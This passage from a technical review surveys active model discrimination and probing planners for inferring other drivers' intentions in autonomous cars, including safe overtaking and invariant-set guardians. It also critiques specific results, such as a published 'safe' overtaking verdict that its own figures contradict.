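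Other drivers fit none of the models. If someone speeds up steadily at 1 m/s² while the ego car brakes, the record soon rules out all three. Harirchi and Ozay call such a record abnormal, and see an advantage in being able to detect one without a model of what went wrong. The user learns that the driver does not meet the models' assumptions, but not what the driver intends. If two models still fit the record, the input has not separated them as its design guarantees, perhaps because the car did not carry out the input as planned.

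A designer could widen the cautious model to include gentle braking. Its records would then overlap more with the malicious model's, so the ego car would need a different and probably harsher input to tell the two apart, and such an input might not exist. Ding and colleagues planned to learn the driver models from data instead of tuning them by hand.

### Probing with probabilities

Planners that use probabilities do not need the possible records to be completely separate. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, start with a probability $b(\varphi)$ for each possible state $\varphi$ of the driver, such as attentive or distracted, and update it after each response:

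$$b_{\text{new}}(\varphi) \propto b(\varphi)\, P(\text{response} \mid \varphi).$$

The car chooses actions that are predicted to reduce the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of uncertainty, while also weighing its ordinary driving goals, including avoiding collisions. To predict how a driver will respond, Sadigh and colleagues assume that the driver roughly maximizes a reward. They learned this reward from demonstrations in a driving simulator, then lowered the weight on avoiding collisions to represent a distracted driver.

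They tested the planner on eight people aged 21 to 26, who drove with a steering wheel and pedals in a two-dimensional simulator and either paid attention to the road or played a game on a phone. To probe the drivers, the car nudged into their lane, braked in front of them or inched into an intersection. Probing gave more accurate probabilities than passive observation for both attentive and distracted drivers. The car also adjusted its probing to the person, unlike a separating input computed offline, which is a fixed sequence. At the intersection, for example, the car stopped and even backed up when the driver was distracted.

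The simulator test had only eight participants, but they were real drivers who did not follow the planner's model exactly. Sadigh and colleagues note that the model may be wrong, that people may dislike being probed, and that probing may make a defensive driver more aggressive.

Later planners add explicit limits on risk. The planner in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* completed 96 percent of 500 simulated lane merges and 94 percent of 500 intersection crossings. A 2025 probing planner by Gadginmath and colleagues completed 92 and 88 percent in the same tests. The newer planner failed in some dense, fast traffic, where it had little room to probe, misjudged aggressive drivers and sometimes crashed.

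*When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026) addresses when to stop probing. Its planner estimates how aggressive the other driver is and computes a "clarity" value, $\beta = 1/(1 + \text{variance})$, which approaches 1 as the estimate becomes more certain. The incentive to probe is proportional to $1 - \beta$, so it fades without a fixed stopping rule. A safety margin shrinks along with it.

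They ran 500 simulations per scenario for each of five planners:

| Planner | Merges completed | Merge collisions | Crossings completed | Crossing collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 94.6% | 1.2% | 93.2% | 1.4% |
| D-MPPI (probes) | 92.6% | 1.4% | 91.6% | 1.6% |
| ID-SMPC (probes) | 91.4% | 1.6% | 90.4% | 1.6% |
| AIG-MPC (later version of Sadigh's method) | 86.6% | 3.0% | 84.4% | 3.2% |
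| RA-MPPI (does not probe) | 85.6% | 3.2% | 82.6% | 3.8% |

The planner by Wang and colleagues completed ten more merges than D-MPPI and had one fewer collision in 500 runs, a small lead that could be chance. Its lead over the later version of Sadigh's method is clearer, although Wang and colleagues reimplemented the competing planners themselves. Their planner took 0.32 s on average to compute a merge action and 0.65 s for a crossing, while the simulation moved in steps of 0.1 s, so it is not yet fast enough for a real car.

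Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on the performance lost to probing, which falls as the estimate becomes more certain. They prove a second bound, on the loss from not knowing the driver's true character, assuming that the estimation errors are on average no larger than the planner's variance implies.

The advantage of a separating input is that its conclusion does not depend on prior probabilities or a confidence threshold. A reviewer can also check its assumptions as a list of bounds. The test can reject every model, whereas a planner that divides its probability between attentive and distracted drivers cannot reject both unless the designer adds that option, because the two probabilities always sum to one.

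The argument for using probabilities is that real drivers differ by degrees. With the invalidation test, one reading just outside the bounds permanently rules out a correct model. A probabilistic planner would only lower that model's probability, and could raise it again later. The planner can also stop probing when more information would not change its plan.

Neither approach can make up for inaccurate driver models. If a probabilistic planner used the three intersection rules, it would also misjudge the careful driver who brakes gently. The cautious rule allows a speed of at most 4.8 m/s at the second reading, while the malicious rule allows the observed 7.46 m/s, so the planner would assign a higher probability to the driver being malicious.

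## Realistic car dynamics, live measurements and safe control

A car on a real road must steer, handle conditions that were unknown when its input was computed, and avoid collisions while it probes other drivers' intentions. In the intersection and lane-change studies by Ding and colleagues, the car models are affine, the input is a fixed sequence, and no constraint sets a minimum distance between the cars. Ozay and her co-authors later worked on nonlinear car models, safe overtaking and safe sets. Yong's group at Arizona State University worked without her on revising the input during the drive.

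### A steering car between two affine bounds

A steering car's sideways speed equals its speed times the sine of its heading angle, and no affine model can reproduce that product exactly. In *Input Design for Nonlinear Model Discrimination via Affine Abstraction* (2018), Singh, Ding and colleagues, including Ozay and Yong, therefore first enclose the nonlinear model between two affine bounds and then compute a separating input for the enclosure. Using the nonlinear model directly would lead to a mixed-integer nonlinear program, which is generally intractable, with no guarantee of finding the optimum.

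Leaving out noise, the bounds on a nonlinear rule $f$ satisfy

$$\underline{A}x + \underline{B}u + \underline{c} \;\le\; f(x,u) \;\le\; \overline{A}x + \overline{B}u + \overline{c}$$

for every state $x$ and input $u$ in a chosen region. This pair of bounds is the affine abstraction. An optimizer looks for the pair with the smallest separation.

The guarantee also holds for the nonlinear models because each enclosure contains everything its model can do in that region. If no output record fits two enclosures, no record fits two of the nonlinear models. But the enclosures also contain movements that no car can make, and the input has to separate the models under those too. The input's objective value can therefore be higher than necessary, and if the bounds are loose, there may be no separating input.

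The guarantee holds only inside the region, which in the example covers speeds of 20 to 30 m/s and headings within 25° of straight ahead. The bounds also exclude the error introduced when Singh and colleagues convert the equations to time steps with Euler's method, which treats rates of change as constant during each step.

The example is a highway lane change with three steps of 0.4 s and a separation threshold of 0.5 m/s. The cars start 10 to 12 m apart at 23 to 27 m/s. The computed inputs make the ego car accelerate and turn towards the other lane, then straighten out. The other driver is again inattentive, cautious or malicious.

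This example tests the enclosure only lightly. The drivers react to the ego car's speed, heading and steering rate, all of which already follow linear equations. The nonlinearity affects only the ego car's position, so the enclosure matters only for keeping the car between its lateral limits of 0.3 and 2.5 m.

The bounds are too loose for that purpose. At 25 m/s and zero heading, a real car has no sideways speed, but the published bounds allow anything from −2.1 to 2.2 m/s. Under these bounds, a car that starts at 1.7 m could reach 2.56 m, past the limit, in one step before any steering takes effect, so no input can rule this out. The program still returns an input because it doesn't enforce the ego car's own limits, the same flaw that Qiang Shen found in the intersection study.

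Any single affine upper bound over the full region must allow at least 2.1 m/s at that point, but narrowing the region to headings within ±0.1 radians could reduce this minimum to about 0.5 m/s. Anyone reproducing the example should also check the gains for heading and steering rate, which are 12 and 14 in the driver rules but 14 and 12 in the matrices.

### Storing inputs for conditions met on the road

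An exact separating input takes too long to recompute while driving. In *Partition-Based Parametric Active Model Discrimination Design with Applications to Driver Intention Estimation*, Niu, Shen and Yong (2019) instead compute many inputs in advance. The car then selects one based on a parameter that is the same under every driver model but becomes known only during the drive, such as the road gradient.

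In Niu and colleagues' lane-change example, the parameter is the speed the ego car's controller aims for, which can be anywhere from 29 to 33 m/s and may change at each step. An input fixed in advance has to work for the whole range. After one step of 0.3 s, this range alone spreads the ego car's possible speeds over 1.2 m/s. They divide the range at 31 m/s, which halves the spread once it is known which half applies.

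They organize the stored inputs in a partition tree:

1. The top of the tree holds an input that works for the whole range.
2. At step 0, the car reads the parameter and moves to the branch for the lower or upper half. That branch holds a new input sequence, and the car applies its first value.
3. At step 1, the car reads the parameter again and moves to one of two further branches. The sequence there keeps the value already applied and changes only the later ones.
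4. The car does the same at step 2.

Splitting the range in half at each of three steps gives eight paths and 14 stored sequences below the top of the tree. Moving down the tree never raises the cost, because the previous sequence still separates the models when the range is narrower. In the simulation, the cost fell at some branches and stayed the same at others, where the new information did not change the optimal input. The tree grows quickly with finer splits, and dividing the range into four parts at each step would require 84 sequences.

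Yong, Niu and Shen's *Partition-based parametric active model discrimination with applications to driver intention estimation*, a US patent granted in March 2024, covers the stored-input method and is held by Arizona State University's governing board. Its first claim covers choosing a stored manoeuvre from sensor data, inferring the other driver's intention from the response, and then acting on that intention. A company would need to consider the patent before using the method in a car.

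Shen and Yong (2020), in *Active Model Discrimination Using Partition-Based Output Feedback Input Design*, build the tree from measurements of the other car instead. Its speed starts anywhere from 28 to 32 m/s, and a first reading above 30 m/s rules out almost all of the lower half, which reduces the uncertainty that the remaining input must account for. With two readings, each falling in one of two halves, the tree has four paths and six stored sequences. The objective value fell along every path, though they show the amounts only in a figure.

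Their method also allows the ego car's input to affect the other driver's constraints, which the exact formulation by Ding and colleagues does not. They suggest adding branches for the models that remain possible, but do not simulate this. If the first reading ruled out one of three driver models, the later inputs would have to separate only one pair of models instead of three.

Shen and Yong assume that every reading lies between 28 and 32 m/s, but their cautious driver can easily leave that range. Suppose this driver starts at 28 m/s while the ego car is moving at 30 m/s with a lateral position of 1.1 m. The driver's rule gives a deceleration of about 4 m/s² even if the ego car does nothing, so the next reading is about 26.8 m/s. The tree has no branch for this reading, and the design does not have to separate the models in such cases. The range should cover every reading the driver models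 can produce.

### Keeping a distance while probing

A separating input can identify a malicious driver and still cause a crash. In the lane-change scenario studied by Singh and colleagues, the malicious car tries to match the ego car's position, and the two collide. The constraints do not rule out collisions, and the input meets its specification because it separates the outputs.

In *Safe Autonomous Overtaking with Intention Estimation* (2019), Chipade, Shen and colleagues, including Ozay, Yong and Dimitra Panagou of the University of Michigan, add a minimum distance. They consider an ego car trying to overtake a lead car on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. The lead driver is either "annoying" and speeds up when the ego car tries to pass, or cautious and slows down.

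In the offline phase, a solver computes the separating input. The ego car must stay at least 4 m behind the lead car, and it can move sideways only if it is driving fast enough, because a real car cannot slide sideways from a standstill. The input lasts one second. The ego car moves sideways at 0.79 m/s for the first half-second, covering about 40 cm, and its acceleration input is zero for the full second.

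In the online phase, the ego car applies this input and uses model invalidation to identify the driver. It then predicts how the lead car will move and decides whether it has time to overtake. If so, it follows a vector field, which assigns a direction of travel to every point on the road. The directions curve around the lead car and towards a target point ahead of it.

Chipade and colleagues measure the minimum distance between the centres of the cars. Each car is 4 m long, so at the minimum their bumpers touch. In the example, the cars' centres start at least 10 m apart and the cars approach each other at no more than 5 m/s for one second, which leaves a gap of at least 1 m between the bumpers. A user with other starting conditions should set a larger minimum.

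The ego car checks whether overtaking is safe by adding together the distance it may need and the distance the oncoming car could cover in the same time. The oncoming car must be farther away than this sum. In the test, the oncoming car was 1,335 m away.

| Lead driver | Worst-case time | Ego car's distance | Oncoming car's distance | Sum | Published verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not identified | 65.45 s | 1,588.10 m | 1,439.90 m | 3,028.00 m | Unsafe |
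| Cautious | 29.34 s | 650.14 m | 645.48 m | 1,295.62 m | Safe |
| Annoying | 29.34 s | 714.86 m | 645.48 m | 1,360.34 m | Safe |

The published conclusion for the annoying driver does not follow from these figures, because the sum exceeds 1,335 m by about 25 m. The simulated manoeuvre still succeeded without a collision, taking 25.08 s and 616 m, less than the worst case.

The benefit of identifying the driver also depends on how much uncertainty Chipade and colleagues assign to each case. They let an unidentified driver's acceleration vary by ±0.15 m/s² and an identified driver's by ±0.1 m/s². In the worst case, the lead car then gains on the target point at 2 m/s if its driver is unidentified and at 1.3 m/s if the driver is identified. The ego car gains on that point at 2.5 m/s, so its advantage over the lead car is only 0.5 m/s with an unidentified driver, compared with 1.2 m/s with an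 identified one. This difference accounts for most of the time saved.

### Safe sets before and after identification

In *Intention-Aware Supervisory Control with Driving Safety Applications*, Sahin, Liu and colleagues (2019), again including Ozay, Panagou and Yong, consider a car that must stay safe for as long as it drives, whether or not it ever identifies the other driver's intention. Their "guardian" monitors the commands of a human driver or an automatic controller and overrides those that could lead to danger.

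The guardian relies on robust controlled invariant sets. A set $C$ of states has this property if

$$\text{for every } q \in C \text{ there is an input } u \text{ such that } f(q,u,w) \in C \text{ for every } w.$$

Here $q$ is the present state of both cars, $u$ is the ego car's input, $w$ is everything the ego car does not control, and $f$ gives the next state. A car that starts in $C$ can therefore stay in $C$ indefinitely, so it can always avoid danger if $C$ contains only safe states.

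In the example, the ego car follows a lead car on a two-lane road. It must stay at least 10 m from the lead car except when driving in the left lane. Sahin and colleagues compute one set for an aggressive lead driver, one for a cautious driver, and one for use before the guardian has identified the type of driver. For this last set, they assume the lead car can change to any speed between 0 and 33.5 m/s in a single step of 0.1 s. No real car can do this, but the assumption covers both kinds of driver.

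The computation starts with the left lane, which is safe because the lead car never leaves the right lane. The algorithm then repeatedly adds safe states from which the ego car can reach the current set in one step. After 12 rounds, it produced the set for an unidentified driver. Sahin and colleagues computed the other two sets starting from this one, so both contain it.

The guardian begins with the set for an unidentified driver and tests both driver models against the observed motion. When it rules one out, it switches to the set for the other. The first set lies inside the second, so the car is already in the new set and has at least one safe input available. If the guardian never identifies the driver, it keeps the original set and the car stays safe.

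The larger set lets the guardian intervene less often. Sahin and colleagues show this with an automatic controller and with recordings of a person overtaking in a driving simulator that had a steering wheel and pedals. In both cases, the guardian would override fewer commands after identifying the lead driver as cautious. They do not report the number of overrides. The simulated lead car followed their cautious rule, so the recordings do not test whether that rule describes real drivers.

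The safety proof assumes that the lead driver follows one of the two models throughout. The guardian never revises its conclusion, so it would not detect a cautious driver who later became aggressive. It also selects one model by ruling out the other. If a driver fitted neither model and the guardian ruled out the cautious one first, it would classify the driver as aggressive and switch to a set that does not guarantee safety with that driver. Keeping the original set until the remaining model had passed its own test would reduce this risk.

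The left lane also has to be free. On the road that Chipade and colleagues consider, an oncoming car may occupy that lane, so the lane could not serve as the starting set.

Sahin and colleagues chose passive identification so that the guardian would interfere as little as possible and never leave the range of safe inputs. A driver whose behavior doesn't reveal their intention can therefore keep the guardian in its restrictive mode indefinitely. A separating input could reveal the intention, but each step would have to be an input the guardian allows at that moment.

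### Recent methods and models learned from data

Researchers outside Ozay's group have also worked on guaranteed input design. For example, Ni, Ornik and colleagues developed a fast method for nonlinear systems, and the *ZETA* library computes inputs that are fixed in advance.

When driver models are learned from data, as Ding and colleagues planned, a model of the correct type can fail a test only because its gains are wrong. In *A Closed-loop Framework to Discriminate Models Using Optimal Control*, Pagnier, Tyloo and colleagues (2026) address this by repeatedly fitting each candidate model to the latest data and then computing the input that makes the fitted models' predictions differ most. The system's response to that input provides the data for the next round.

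Pagnier and colleagues used the method in a laboratory experiment to discriminate between models of the electric current that light produces in cells with light-sensitive proteins. The same loop could adjust the gains in driver models, but it doesn't guarantee that the models can be separated. They expect it to converge if at least one model is as complex as the real system, but give only a heuristic argument for this. Several rounds of probing would also be harder to justify on a road than in a laboratory.

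*Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) likewise describes inputs that separate the predictions of different fault models, by maximizing an average of the distances between pairs. This meets a necessary condition for reliable identification but not a sufficient one, because the average can be large even when one pair is close together. The separation condition used by Ozay's group does not allow this.

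Components learned from data can have guarantees. *Data-Driven Sensor Fault Diagnosis with Proven Guarantees* (2025) presents neural networks that detect sensor faults and a proof that their estimates converge. The proof covers how the networks process signals, but not which input would reveal a fault. Combining learning with a separating input would also require bounds on the learned driver model's error.

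In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) address the related problem of inferring the stages of a robot's task from its behaviour. They describe the task as a reward machine, a diagram of stages and the events that lead from one to the next. Many machines may fit what the robot has done so far, so the researchers look for pairs of past routes on which about half of the candidates differ from the rest. They then check whether the robot would act differently after the two routes, which can eliminate many candidates at once.

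In a simulated warehouse task, more than 150,000 candidate machines fitted the initial data, and Shehab and colleagues kept 10,000 of them. When they used 100 candidates at a time to choose the queries, they found the correct machine, apart from differences in naming, in all 15 trials by the time the routes were 12 steps long. Random queries had made no progress by 20 steps. As in active model discrimination, the aim is to choose the most informative test, but here the test is a question about a known policy rather than a physical input. The method requires the probabilities of the robot's actions after any given route, which nobody has for a human driver.
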